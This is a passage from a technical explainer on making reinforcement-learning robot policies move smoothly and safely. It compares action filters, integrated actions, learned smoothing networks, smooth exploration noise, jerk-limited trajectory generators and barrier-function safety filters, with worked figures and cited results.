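| 5 Hz | 34% | 30 ms |
| 10 Hz | 19% | 13 ms |

The filter removes two thirds of a 5 Hz tremor's amplitude and therefore two thirds of its jerk. It keeps most of the amplitude of a deliberate 1 Hz movement but delays the movement by 72 ms.

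The effect of β depends on the control rate. If β stays at 0.8, doubling the control rate to 100 commands a second halves the filter's time constant and doubles its cutoff frequency. Restoring the original filter at that rate would require β = 0.894.

### Less jerk, but no limit on it

Suppose the policy outputs a target angle that jumps by 0.5 rad in one step. Without a filter, the third difference of the commanded angles is 0.5, −1.0 and 0.5 rad over three successive steps. Dividing by Δt³ (0.000008 s³) gives a peak jerk magnitude of 125,000 rad/s³.

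With β = 0.8, the commanded angles are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244 rad. Their differences are:

- first: 0.1, 0.08, 0.064
- second: 0.1, −0.02, −0.016
- third: 0.1, −0.12, 0.004

The peak jerk is now 0.12 / 0.000008, or 15,000 rad/s³. This is about an eighth of the original, but still almost 40 times the highest joint limit cited for the KUKA arm, 400 rad/s³. A jump of 1 rad doubles the unfiltered peak to 250,000 rad/s³ and the filtered peak to 30,000. Because the filter reduces jerk by a fixed factor, only the range of actions that the policy can choose limits the result.

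Meeting a jerk limit by strengthening the filter adds a long delay. Bringing the half-radian jump under 400 rad/s³ would require a β of about 0.994, which delays slow signals by more than three seconds. A motion planned to stay within the same limit could cover the half radian in about a third of a second if jerk were the only constraint.

A first-order filter does badly here because it removes the jump in position but leaves a jump in velocity. The command reaches its top speed in one step and then slows down. Each further filter in series smooths one more derivative. Two copies of the β = 0.8 filter reduce the peak jerk to 2,500 rad/s³ with a delay of 160 ms, and three reduce it to 500 rad/s³ with a delay of 240 ms. A single first-order filter with the same 240 ms delay would leave a peak jerk of about 5,200 rad/s³.

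### Moving averages and Butterworth filters

A moving average replaces each command with the mean of the last N actions. It turns a jump into an even ramp that finishes after N steps, and it delays every frequency by (N − 1)/2 steps. Averaging nine actions gives the same 80 ms delay as the first-order filter. Nine actions span one full cycle of a 5.6 Hz oscillation, so the average removes it completely, but it lets through more than a fifth of the amplitude of an 8 Hz oscillation.

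Engineers design a Butterworth filter to leave frequencies below the cutoff as nearly unchanged as possible. Its order sets how steeply the response falls above the cutoff. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Robot Cooperation via Sequential World Models*, use the first-order version:

y[t] = (1 − β)/2 · (a[t] + a[t−1]) + β · y[t−1]

β = (1 − tan(πf_c/fs)) / (1 + tan(πf_c/fs))

where f_c is the cutoff frequency and fs the number of commands a second. Their paper prints a minus sign before the last term, but the sign has to be a plus. With a minus and β = 0.8, a constant action of 1 would produce a command of 0.11. Because the filter averages two neighbouring actions, it entirely removes an action that reverses at every step.

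The table compares these filters at 50 commands a second. Both Butterworth filters have the same 1.8 Hz cutoff as the first-order filter.

| Filter | Peak jerk after a 0.5 rad jump (rad/s³) | Delay of slow signals | 5 Hz tremor that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 125,000 | 0 ms | 100% |
| First-order, β = 0.8 | 15,000 | 80 ms | 34% |
| Moving average of 9 | 6,900 | 80 ms | 11% |
| First-order Butterworth | 7,300 | 89 ms | 33% |
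| Second-order Butterworth | 1,100 | 126 ms | 12% |
| Three first-order in series | 500 | 240 ms | 4% |

The second-order Butterworth filter removes most of the jerk and adds about half as much delay as the three filters in series. But its output overshoots by about 4% when the command jumps, so the filtered command could pass a joint's end stop if the target is close to the stop.

Zhao and colleagues filter at an earlier stage to avoid delaying the finished command. A planner controls their four-legged robots by sampling hundreds of short action sequences, predicting the outcome of each and favouring the best. The filter smooths the random noise used to build these sequences, so the predictions already account for the smoothing. They ran the method on two physical robots but did not test it without the filter.

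### Integrated actions

A designer can also let the policy choose how much the command changes, and add up the changes:

q[t] = q[t−1] + d · a[t]

If the action a lies between −1 and 1, the target angle q can move by at most d per step. With d = 0.02 rad and 50 steps a second, the commanded velocity never exceeds 1 rad/s. In *Improving temporal smoothness of deterministic reinforcement learning policies with continuous actions*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen call this derivative control and say the added integration smooths a rough action signal.

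This limits velocity, but its limit on jerk is too high to be useful. A policy that switches between −1 and 1 at every step commands a jerk of 4d/Δt³, or 10,000 rad/s³. The designer could instead integrate three times, so that the action sets the jerk and the action's range becomes the jerk limit. The policy would then have to brake early enough to keep velocity and position within bounds, which is harder to learn.

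Integration also accumulates errors. With d = 0.02, an output that is wrong by only 0.01 moves the target by 0.01 rad every second until the policy corrects it. An engineer can add a mild filter to a finished policy, but adding an integrator to a policy trained to output angles would not work, so the policy has to be trained with integration from the start.

### Why delay matters

A robot that balances or tracks a target runs in a feedback loop: it measures an error, acts on it and measures again. A simple model of such a loop is

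de/dt = −k · e(t − T)

where e is the error, k the strength of the correction and T the delay. Without delay, any positive k makes the error shrink. With delay, the correction depends on an error that may no longer exist, so the robot keeps pushing after it has reached the target and overshoots. If k · T exceeds π/2, each overshoot is larger than the last and the loop is unstable.

With a delay of 0.24 s, k must stay below 6.5 per second. Adding the β = 0.8 filter lowers this limit to about 5.3. A policy that was stable without the filter may therefore oscillate with it, and the oscillation is slow enough that the filter preserves most of its amplitude.

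Delay also weakens recovery from a push. If the policy responds with a sudden change in command, the filter passes on 20% of the change at once and 67% after 80 ms, while the robot keeps falling. In 80 ms, a 1 m pole with its weight at the top leans about 28% further, and a 0.2 m pole about 75% further, so the same filter weakens a small robot's recovery more than a large one's.

*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* states that filtering the actions significantly weakens the robot's response to disturbances and can harm dynamic movements. It relies on earlier work for this claim and does not measure the effect. The mechanics generally support the claim, but the size of the loss depends on how much delay the robot already has and how fast it falls.

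### Adding a filter after training: the skid-steer loader

A heavy construction machine is close to the best case for a filter. In *Heavy Metal Acrobatics*, Lorentz, Egli and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to balance a 5-tonne skid-steer loader on its two front wheels. One policy also drives the loader at a commanded speed while balancing. That policy issues 50 commands a second, and its reward penalizes the squared command and the squared change in the command.

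The second penalty has a weight of 0.2 in the driving policy and 2 in the policy that only balances. Lorentz and colleagues weakened it because the driving policy needs more abrupt commands to follow the commanded speed, for example when the operator asks it to reverse.

On the real machine, they passed the policy's actions through a first-order filter with β = 0.8, a value they found by trial. They report that the policy could run without the filter but behaved better with it. They do not report how much better, or give separate results for filtered and unfiltered runs. The filter therefore refined a policy that already worked, unlike the protective filter in the cart-and-pole study.

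Without the filter, the loader's wheels respond 0.24 s after a command. The filter raises this delay to about 0.32 s for slow commands. Two features of the training probably helped the policy work despite the delay. The simulator included a neural network, trained on data from the machine, that reproduced the hydraulic delay, and the policy received a record of its actions over the previous 1.8 s.

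Lorentz and colleagues also balanced a 100 kg vehicle on two wheels, which they note was harder because a lighter vehicle needs faster and more precise commands. A filter with an 80 ms delay would probably degrade control more on this vehicle, but they describe no filter for it.

If the filter is added after training, an engineer can adjust β on the machine within minutes, but the policy then controls a machine that responds more slowly than the one it trained on. With a weak filter, the slower response may stay within the range of variation used in simulation, but a strong filter can push it outside that range.

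### Training through the filter

The alternative is to put the filter into the simulator, so that the policy learns with the delay. Christmann and colleagues describe a filter as a constraint on the environment, not on the policy. The policy can then learn to start a movement earlier, which it can't do if the filter is added only after training.

For filtering to work, the policy needs to know the previous filtered command, which the filter stores. Suppose the policy receives the same sensor readings twice and chooses an action of 0.5 each time. If the previous filtered command was 0.4, the new one is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42. If it was −0.4, the new one is −0.22, and the joint moves the other way. The same observation and action lead to different outcomes, which breaks the Markov property just as a penalty on past actions does.

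Christmann and colleagues point out that a history of past actions and observations solves the problem but requires a larger network. A first-order filter can require far fewer extra inputs, because y[t−1] contains everything the filter stores. A robot with 12 joints needs 12 extra inputs. Supplying only the last raw action would not be enough, since earlier actions still determine most of the stored value. A moving average of nine actions needs the last eight, or 96 inputs for the same robot.

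A policy that can see the filter's memory can also learn to cancel the filter. To reach a desired command y* in one step, it solves the filter equation for the action:

a[t] = y[t−1] + (y* − y[t−1]) / (1 − β)

To cancel the filter at β = 0.8, the policy has to exaggerate every change fivefold. To move the command from 0 to 0.5 rad at once, it outputs 2.5 and then returns to 0.5. The robot then receives the original jump, with the same 125,000 rad/s³ of jerk. Christmann and colleagues warn that filtering can make the raw outputs oscillate more. This can happen because, if rapid commands increase the task reward, training favours outputs exaggerated enough to produce them despite the filter.

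Limiting the range of the actions prevents most of this. If no action may exceed 1 rad, the command needs four steps to pass 0.5 rad. An action-rate penalty on the raw outputs also discourages it, because making a change five times as large makes the squared penalty 25 times as large. A penalty on the filtered commands would not include this increase. A smoothness score is also ambiguous unless the researchers state whether they measured the actions before or after the filter.

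Training through a filter also affects exploration. If the exploration noise is independent from step to step, the β = 0.8 filter cuts its amplitude to a third and its average squared change per step to 1/45. This protects a physical robot, but the policy tries a narrower range of movements and may learn more slowly unless the designer increases the noise.

### Filter or penalty?

A filter weakens all abrupt commands equally, even those whose task reward would outweigh a penalty for abruptness. But it still works in states the policy did not encounter in training.

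Several studies that discuss filters do not test them. Christmann and colleagues call filtering effective and quite common in robotics, but their benchmark excludes both filters and reward penalties. *Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* does not include a filtered policy in its comparison either. De Cooman and colleagues argue that filters, integrated actions and reward penalties all become cumbersome on realistic tasks. Their experiments support this only for penalties, which reduced performance in simulated motorway driving when heavily weighted.

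These studies therefore don't measure whether filters or penalties work better. A fair test would adjust the strength of each until the robot's joints moved equally smoothly, then compare task performance and recovery from pushes. A filter added after training may do worse only because the policy wasn't trained with it, so the test would also need to include a policy trained through the filter.

### Filters inside the network

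A fixed filter delays every command equally, whether the robot is standing still or about to fall. SmODE, a network by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ODE-Based Smoothing Neural Network for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, makes the time constant depend on the situation. In continuous time, a first-order filter with input I and output x follows

dx/dt = (I − x) / τ

A long time constant τ makes x smoother but slower. Each SmODE neuron instead follows

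dx/dt = f · (g − x)

where f and g are functions that the network learns. The value of f takes the place of 1/τ, so the neuron can respond quickly in one state and filter heavily in another. The function g takes the place of the input and sets the range within which x can move.

Training adds two terms to the policy's loss. One penalises large f to lengthen the time constants, and the other keeps the range set by g small. Wang and colleagues prove that the action can then change only at a bounded rate. If the policy outputs target angles, this bounds the commanded velocity but not the jerk, and training determines the bound, not the robot's specification.

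They tested the network on a simulated car that changes lanes, with random noise in its observations. The table gives the average change between successive actions, followed by the return (closer to zero is better). LipsNet is the network that limits its own steepness, and model predictive control is a conventional method that plans using a model of the car.

| Controller | Noise of 0.05 | Noise of 0.20 |
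|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.312; −1.111 | 0.964; −3.087 |
| LipsNet | 0.069; −0.893 | 0.221; −1.112 |
| SmODE | 0.061; −0.778 | 0.176; −0.926 |
| Model predictive control | 0.238; −0.818 | 0.706; −2.252 |

At the higher noise level, SmODE reduced action changes by 81.7% compared with an ordinary network. LipsNet reduced them by 77%, so SmODE's learned filter added only about 5 percentage points. SmODE also achieved a better return, which a fixed filter would not necessarily do.

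On eight other simulated tasks, most of them involving robots, the reduction compared with an ordinary network ranged from 6% to 55%. SmODE had the smoothest actions on every task but not always the highest return. The gain in return was largest where noise had badly degraded the ordinary policy. On a two-legged walker with the stronger noise, SmODE's return was 5,037, against 1,597 for the ordinary network. The smoothness figures for that robot are less certain, because the paper gives two values for what appears to be the same policy (1.30 in one table and 1.03 in another).

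Wang and colleagues also removed each loss term in turn on a small control problem. Both terms helped, but the one that limits the neurons' range mattered more than the one that lengthens the time constants, so heavier filtering was not the main source of the improvement there. Training takes two to three times as long as with an ordinary network, because the program solves the neurons' equations in six small steps for every action.

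*LipsNet++* (2025), by Song and colleagues, filters the network's observations rather than its commands. The first layer splits the observations into frequencies with a Fourier transform and multiplies them by a matrix that learns to keep the useful frequencies and suppress those that carry mostly noise. The second layer turns the result into an action, with a penalty on the Jacobian to limit how sharply the action changes with the layer's input.

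The two layers thus reduce the sensor noise and the policy's sensitivity to it. Song and colleagues report state-of-the-art smoothness and resistance to noise in simulated and physical experiments.

Filtering the observations still involves a trade-off between suppressing noise and responding quickly. A sudden reading may be a sensor error or a real push, and a filter that suppresses the error also delays the response to the push. A learned filter can manage this trade-off better than a fixed one if noise and real motion have different frequencies on that robot.

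### Smoother noise during training

When a robot learns on physical hardware, a designer can smooth the exploration noise without changing the policy's own commands. An early method used Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, which amounts to ordinary random noise passed through a first-order filter, so each value stays close to the last. De Cooman and colleagues note that this also helps exploration, because independent noise at short time steps tends to cancel out before the robot has moved anywhere new.

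Raffin and colleagues developed a different method, generalised state-dependent exploration (gSDE), for robots such as their tendon-driven neck. They compute the noise from the policy's own internal features, z(s), which the network derives from the state s:

noise = W · z(s)

The program draws new random weights W every n steps. Between draws, the same state always produces the same noise, so the noise changes only as fast as the robot's features do. The action can still jump at each draw. A larger n makes these jumps rarer but lets the robot try fewer variations in the same time.

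Raffin and colleagues used this interval to trade smoothness against performance, and trained policies directly on the neck, a four-legged robot and a radio-controlled car. They report less wear during training and competitive results on standard simulated tasks. Unlike a command filter, gSDE adds no delay to the policy's corrections. But it does not smooth the finished policy's commands, because that policy runs without exploration noise.

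## How do hard constraints guarantee a limit?

A program between the policy and the robot enforces hard constraints by passing on only commands within set limits on position, velocity, acceleration and jerk. Unlike a low-pass filter, it caps the jerk whatever the policy outputs, even before training. But a command can meet every limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable.

### Why clipping the next command fails

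The simplest constraint is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a limit with the limit itself. Suppose a joint approaches its angle limit at 1 rad/s and receives 50 commands a second, so the target angle advances by 0.02 rad per step. If the program clips only the angle, the target's velocity falls to zero in one step at the limit, with a deceleration of 50 rad/s² and a peak jerk of 2,500 rad/s³.

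Suppose the joint also has an acceleration limit of 10 rad/s² and a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³. It then needs 0.2 s and 0.1 rad to stop. A program that checks only the next position detects no problem until the joint is 0.02 rad from the end. Even if the joint then brakes as hard as its limits allow, it reaches the end position at 0.98 rad/s. Stopping in time would take a deceleration of at least 25 rad/s².

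To derive the stopping time, let v be the joint's velocity, a its acceleration limit and J its jerk limit. The deceleration grows at the rate J until it reaches a, stays there, and then returns to zero at the same rate. Each ramp takes a/J and removes half as much velocity as full deceleration would in that time. If the whole stop takes T, then

v = a · (T − a/J)

T = v/a + a/J

The velocity falls symmetrically from v to zero, so its average is v/2 and the stopping distance is

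d = v/2 · (v/a + a/J)

These formulas hold if v ≥ a²/J, because the two ramps alone remove a²/J of velocity. A slower joint never reaches full deceleration and stops in a time of 2√(v/J), over a distance of v√(v/J).

A joint that is still speeding up needs much more room:

| Joint at 1 rad/s | Time to stop | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Steady speed, no jerk limit | 0.10 s | 0.05 rad |
| Steady speed, jerk limit | 0.20 s | 0.10 rad |
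| Accelerating at 10 rad/s², jerk limit | 0.35 s | 0.32 rad |

In the last case the joint reaches 1.5 rad/s before it starts to slow down, because the jerk limit lets its acceleration fall only gradually. Even a velocity limit therefore requires looking ahead, as *TrueÆdapt* points out. A joint with acceleration a₀ speeds up by another a₀²/(2J) while its acceleration falls to zero, which is 0.5 rad/s here. To stay below 1 rad/s, it has to start reducing its acceleration at 0.5 rad/s.

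Control theorists call a state viable if at least one allowed motion from it never breaks a limit. *VBOC* (2023), a method for finding the viable states of a robot arm, proves that if a position is viable at a given velocity, it is also viable at any fraction of that velocity, provided the motors can hold the arm against gravity in every position. A hard constraint has to keep the robot in viable states, so it must account for the whole braking motion and not just the next command.

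### Leaving a valid choice at every step

In 2021, Kiemel and Kröger published a method that offers the policy only viable choices. At each decision, the program calculates the range of accelerations, from a_min to a_max, that a joint can have at the next decision without making a later violation unavoidable. The policy outputs a number m between −1 and 1 for each joint, and the program maps it onto the range:

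a[t+1] = a_min + (1 + m)/2 · (a_max − a_min)

If the range is −4 to 2 rad/s², an output of 0.5 gives an acceleration of 0.5 rad/s². The acceleration changes linearly between decisions, so the jerk is constant in each interval. Every output produces a valid motion, whereas clipping turns all outputs beyond a limit into the same command, so the policy can't learn from the differences between them.

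The program finds the highest acceleration that each of the four limits allows and takes the smallest. The position limit is the hardest to handle. The highest allowable acceleration is the one after which the joint, braking as hard as it can, reaches the position limit with exactly zero velocity. However, the policy can change the acceleration only when it makes a decision. At 10 decisions a second, ideal braking might require a switch after 0.137 s, when the only options are 0.1 s and 0.2 s. Kiemel and Kröger solve this in four stages:

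1. The program first pretends that the jerk can change at any moment. It applies the strongest negative jerk until the deceleration reaches its limit, calculates when that happens, and moves this time to the following decision.
2. With that switch fixed, it calculates when the joint would reach the position limit and moves this time to the next decision too. Without this adjustment, the joint oscillates.
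3. With the arrival time fixed, it calculates when the jerk should switch to its maximum, and moves that switch to a decision as well.
4. With every switch at a decision, it solves for the highest acceleration the joint can have at the next one.

The result is a complete braking plan that fits the policy's timing. If the policy chooses the highest acceleration, the rest of the plan is still available at the next decision, so the range of valid accelerations never becomes empty. In a test with random outputs, the range became very narrow at one point but still contained a valid acceleration.

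The program uses formulas derived in advance, so it needs no iterative solver. Each decision takes 111 µs per joint, or about 0.8 ms for a seven-joint arm.

### How the method compares with penalties

Kiemel and Kröger tested the method on a simulated KUKA iiwa arm that had to move all its joints as fast as possible for five seconds. For comparison, they trained policies with two kinds of penalty, neither of which applied to jerk. The hard penalty set the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a position or velocity limit. The soft penalty reduced the reward gradually once a position or velocity passed 50% of its limit.

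Each trained policy ran 1,000 times. In the table, 1.00 is the limit, and the violation rate is the share of trajectories that exceeded at least one limit.

| Method | Decisions per second | Mean velocity | Violation rate | Highest position | Highest velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | 240 | 0.91 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft penalty | 240 | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Hard penalty | 240 | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |
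| Hard constraint | 20 | 0.88 | 0.0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft penalty | 20 | 0.44 | 1.2% | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| Hard penalty | 20 | 0.58 | 41.5% | 1.14 | 1.69 |

The constrained policy was the fastest and broke no limits. At 240 decisions a second, it came within 1% of the best possible mean velocity, 0.921.

The size of the advantage depends partly on the test's design. The soft penalty began at half the limit, and mean velocity under it was 0.51, close to that threshold. A penalty that began at 90% might have allowed faster motion, perhaps with more violations. The task also rewards a policy for working right at its limits, where a penalty conflicts most with the task reward. In a task that seldom approaches the limits, the penalties would probably reduce speed less. The penalties did not cover jerk, so the results don't show how well a jerk penalty would keep a policy within a jerk limit.

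A motion can stay within a jerk limit and still not be smooth. Under a limit of 100 rad/s³, a joint can tremble at 5 Hz with an amplitude of 0.003 rad, and the constraint does nothing to make the policy reduce the tremor.

### How often the policy should decide

Because the method accounts for the time between decisions, the designer can choose the decision rate freely. Kiemel and Kröger tested this on a second simulated task, in which the arm follows a reference motion while balancing a ball on a plate. One version of the task rewards keeping the ball near its starting point, and the other rewards only keeping it on the plate. The table gives the success rates.

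| Decisions per second | Ball in place | Ball on plate |
|---|---|---|
| None (reference motion only) | 0.6% | 4.7% |
| 240 | 0.5% | 33.5% |
| 120 | 81.1% | 85.8% |
| 20 | 99.4% | 98.5% |
| 2.5 | 0.0% | 94.8% |

At 2.5 decisions a second, the ball can roll for 0.4 s before the policy responds, which is too long to keep it in place. The policy also fails at 240 decisions a second. Kiemel and Kröger explain that it is hard to tell which action had which effect at that rate, because the arm's controller smooths the commands and the ball's inertia delays its reaction.

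The jerk limit probably adds to this problem. With a limit of 100 rad/s³, a joint's acceleration can change by up to 5 rad/s² from one decision to the next at 20 decisions a second, but by only about 0.4 rad/s² at 240. At the higher rate, each decision has little effect and random decisions tend to cancel out. In the speed task, random outputs produced a mean velocity of 0.43 at 20 decisions a second and 0.21 at 240.

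The higher rate nevertheless did slightly better on the speed task. Training also converged after fewer trajectories at 240 decisions a second, 48,900 against 107,250 at 20. But each trajectory at 240 contained 12 times as many decisions, so the policy at 20 learned from less than a fifth as many decisions in total. Generating 1,000 s of motion also took less computing time at the lower rate, 71 s against 544 s.

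Kiemel and Kröger transferred a ball-balancing policy from simulation to a physical arm, where it made 20 decisions a second. They took no special measures to correct for errors in the simulation. They describe the transfer as successful but give no success rate.

### Online trajectory generators

An online trajectory generator takes a target from the policy and computes a motion that reaches it within velocity, acceleration and jerk limits. If the target changes, the generator computes a new motion from the joint's current state. Two well-known generators are Reflexxes, which Kröger developed, and the newer Ruckig, which Berscheid and Kröger (2021) describe in *Jerk-limited Real-time Trajectory Generation with Arbitrary Target States*.

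Both aim for the fastest motion within the limits. In such a motion, the slowest joint always has a jerk of J, −J or zero, and the motion has at most seven phases. For example, a joint with limits of 2 rad/s, 10 rad/s² and 100 rad/s³ can move 1 rad from rest to rest in 0.8 s:

| Phase | Duration | Jerk (rad/s³) | Velocity at the end (rad/s) | Position at the end (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 100 | 0.5 | 0.017 |
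| 2 | 0.1 s | 0 | 1.5 | 0.117 |
| 3 | 0.1 s | −100 | 2.0 | 0.300 |
| 4 | 0.2 s | 0 | 2.0 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 0.1 s | −100 | 1.5 | 0.883 |
| 6 | 0.1 s | 0 | 0.5 | 0.983 |
| 7 | 0.1 s | 100 | 0 | 1.000 |

Ruckig tries every type of profile that could be fastest and discards those that break a limit. It does this for each joint, then slows the faster joints so that all of them arrive together. If a joint has to arrive with a given velocity, some later arrival times may be impossible. In one of Berscheid and Kröger's examples, the joint starts and ends at a velocity of 1 and can arrive after 1.35 to 2.0 time units or at any time from 2.6 onwards, but not in between. Ruckig finds these gaps and chooses the earliest arrival time that every joint can meet.

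Ruckig's calculation for seven joints took 20 µs on average and 123 µs at worst, so it fits into a 1 ms control cycle. Berscheid and Kröger tested Ruckig on more than a billion random motions, and it reached the target within a tiny tolerance every time. The motions took as long as those from Reflexxes, which supports the claim that both find the fastest motion.

Ruckig's calculation does not include position limits. Suppose a joint is moving at 1 rad/s under the acceleration and jerk limits above, and the policy sets a target only 0.05 rad ahead. The joint overshoots the target by nearly 0.05 rad before coming back. If the target is close to an end stop, the joint can hit the stop. The designer therefore needs a separate check to ensure that the joint has enough distance to stop.

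Another problem arises when a program uses a trajectory generator to find the highest safe acceleration at each of the policy's decisions. Kiemel and Kröger tried this with Reflexxes, which assumes that the acceleration can change at any time. At 300 decisions a second, the motion was nearly identical to that produced by their own method. At 10 decisions a second, it exceeded the position and velocity limits, and at 4 it reached neither limit.

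The fastest motion is rarely the smoothest, because it uses the full jerk limit whenever that saves time. *Online Generation of Collision-Free Trajectories in Dynamic Environments* (2026) reports that its generator reduced total absolute jerk by an average factor of 3.3 compared with Ruckig and ran almost three times as fast. *C^∞ Smooth Trajectory Planning with Application to Soft Robots* (2026) compares another generator with Ruckig on a Franka FR3 arm, first under the same limits and then with every motion lasting 4 s, so that any reduction in jerk cannot come from moving more slowly.

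### Pairing a policy with a generator

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Jerk-Bounded Trajectory Generator* (Alizadeh Kolagar, Heydari Shahna and Mattila, 2024) uses a policy to move three sliding joints of a simulated seven-joint heavy-duty arm so that its tip reaches a target. The policy chooses a velocity for each of these joints 20 times a second. The generator turns each choice into a smooth, jerk-limited change of velocity at 1,000 points a second, and a low-level controller follows the result at 2,000 steps a second.

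As in Kiemel and Kröger's method, the program maps the policy's output onto a safe range, here of velocities. The generator first works out which velocities the joint can reach by the next decision. A table then gives, for each distance from the joint's end positions, the highest velocity from which it can still stop in time. The researchers compute this table before training, which saves time while the robot runs. With their limits of 0.15 m/s, 1 m/s² and 100 m/s³, a joint at full speed needs about 1.2 cm to stop if it brakes without interruption.

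This design makes the joint slower to change speed, because its acceleration must return to zero before each new decision. The acceleration has to build up and return to zero within each 0.05 s interval, so the velocity can change by at most 0.034 m/s per interval. Reaching full speed from rest takes five intervals, or 0.25 s, while a single uninterrupted ramp would take 0.17 s. During a long ramp, the acceleration also rises and falls 20 times a second, which stays within the jerk limit but could excite a vibration in a large, flexible arm.

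Alizadeh Kolagar and colleagues show that the trained policy reached targets and the simulated joints closely followed the planned motion. They do not compare this policy with one without the generator, so the generator's effect on task performance is unknown.

Many newer policies output an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, instead of a single target. This makes a generator harder to use. *GROOVE* notes that Ruckig plans from a starting state and a target state, so keeping to the path between them requires extra limits on deviation. *LiPo* (2025) sets such a limit by adjusting a chunk to minimise squared jerk while keeping every joint within a fixed distance of the policy's path. The hard limit is on deviation, so jerk falls only as far as that limit permits.

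### Filters that solve an optimisation problem

A separate range for each joint is not enough when a limit depends on several joints at once. Whether a robot's two arms collide, for example, depends on all their angles. An optimisation-based filter instead looks for the allowed command u that is closest to the policy's command u_policy:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to the limits

If the limits are linear in u, this is a quadratic program, which standard software can solve many times a second. When the policy's command already satisfies the limits, the filter leaves it unchanged.

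Many of these filters use control barrier functions to look ahead. A barrier function h is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant, so the robot may approach the boundary only at a speed proportional to its distance from it. For an upper joint limit, h is q_max − q, and the requirement becomes

v ≤ α · (q_max − q)

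*A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (2026) uses this filter with α = 5. A joint may move toward its limit at up to 0.5 rad/s when it is 0.1 rad away, and at up to 0.1 rad/s when it is 0.02 rad away. Each joint has its own limits, so the quadratic program splits into one simple formula per joint.

This filter keeps the joint within its position limit but does not limit jerk. A joint that approaches at a steady 1 rad/s reaches the filter's boundary 0.2 rad from its limit. From there its velocity has to shrink in proportion to the remaining distance, so the joint immediately starts to decelerate at 5 rad/s². At 50 commands a second, that is a jerk of 250 rad/s³.

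Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues apply the idea to accelerations in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026). Their filter limits position, velocity, torque and the distance between parts of the robot. For a position limit, the requirement is

acceleration ≤ −λv + λ²/(4ζ²) · (q_max − q)

where λ sets how sharply the joint brakes near the limit, and ζ ≥ 1 makes the approach more cautious. On a Kinova arm, a policy started from an unfamiliar position drove a joint past its limit, and the arm shut down. With the filter, the joint stayed within its limit. When the policy broke no limits on its own, the filter had no measurable effect on the arm's path.

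This filter doesn't limit jerk either, so the acceleration can jump from one step to the next. A jerk limit is easy to write down as a constraint that the acceleration change by at most J · Δt per step. *ADEPT* (2026), which trains an arm and hand for dexterous tasks, includes a quadratic program of this kind. It caps acceleration at 7.5 to 20 rad/s² for the arm's joints and 22.5 rad/s² for the hand's 16 joints, with corresponding caps on jerk. The program acts after a separate term that pushes joints away from their position limits. That push becomes very strong near a position limit, so the caps could weaken it when it is most needed.

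Model predictive control avoids some of these conflicts by optimising a whole sequence of future steps. *FluxVLA Engine* (2026), a software platform for robots that act on images and instructions, uses it to smooth action chunks. For each joint, it finds the motion that best follows the policy's chunk within velocity, acceleration and jerk limits. The platform also offers Ruckig, which *FluxVLA Engine* reports takes less time to compute but follows the chunk less closely.

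The planned sequence has to be long enough for the joint to stop. If a joint needs 0.2 s to stop and the program plans only 0.1 s ahead, it can react to a position limit too late, just as clipping does. Requiring each plan to end at rest solves this. With Ruckig, *FluxVLA Engine* can let a motion continue until it is nearly at rest and then compress it to the length of the chunk, but it warns that the limits need checking again afterwards. Compressing a 1.1 s motion into 1 s, for example, raises its jerk by 33%.

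### When no action satisfies every limit

A quadratic program has no solution if its limits contradict each other, but the robot still needs a command. *Safe, Task-Consistent Manipulation with Operational Space Control Barrier Functions* (2025) warns that this can happen when a filter combines many barriers with limits on the command itself. A jerk limit makes such conflicts more likely. For example, a joint that is 0.05 rad from its end position and moving at 1 rad/s must immediately decelerate at 10 rad/s² to stop in time, but a jerk limit of 100 rad/s³ allows its acceleration to change by only 2 rad/s² in the next 0.02 s.

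Muraccioli and colleagues encountered this problem when a simulated Unitree H1 humanoid walked over uneven ground. They tested two versions of the filter, one that stays close to the policy's torques and one that stays close to the resulting accelerations. The first had no solution about 5% of the time and the second about 11%. As a fallback, they tried either applying a torque against each joint's motion or returning to the policy's own command with the torque clipped. The robot typically lasted 10 to 11 s with either fallback, and the difference was not statistically significant.

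Neither fallback guarantees the limits. Muraccioli and colleagues suggest ranking the limits instead, so that the program relaxes torque and velocity limits before position and collision limits. By the same reasoning, a designer might relax a jerk limit before a position limit, since hitting an end stop causes a much larger jolt.

A better solution is to enter only states from which the robot can stop safely. *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2021) does this for collisions and torque. At each decision, the program simulates the policy's chosen motion followed by a braking motion that brings the robot to rest. If it finds no violation, the robot carries out the chosen motion. Otherwise, the robot follows the braking motion from the previous decision, which has already passed the test. A robot that starts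 safely at rest therefore always has a tested way to stop.

On a simulated ARMAR-6 humanoid, both arms had to reach as many targets as possible in eight seconds:

| Training and use | Targets reached | Episodes with a collision | Decisions replaced by braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 18.57 | 64.8% | – |
| Protection added after training | 14.86 | 0% | 23.0% |
| Protection throughout | 16.08 | 0% | 9.1% |
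| Protection throughout, reward based on planned motion | 17.60 | 0% | 7.0% |

The robot reached 20% fewer targets when the protection was added only after training. When the protection was active during training, the policy learned to avoid motions that would trigger braking, and the best version reached only 5% fewer targets.

Enforcing torque limits reduced performance more in a crowded workspace. In a test that cut the permitted torque by 40%, one industrial arm without torque protection exceeded the limit in 52.3% of episodes, and two arms did so in 84.3%. Protection eliminated the violations, but the single arm reached 8% fewer targets and the pair 27% fewer. The policies were trained without protection, so training with it might have reduced the loss.

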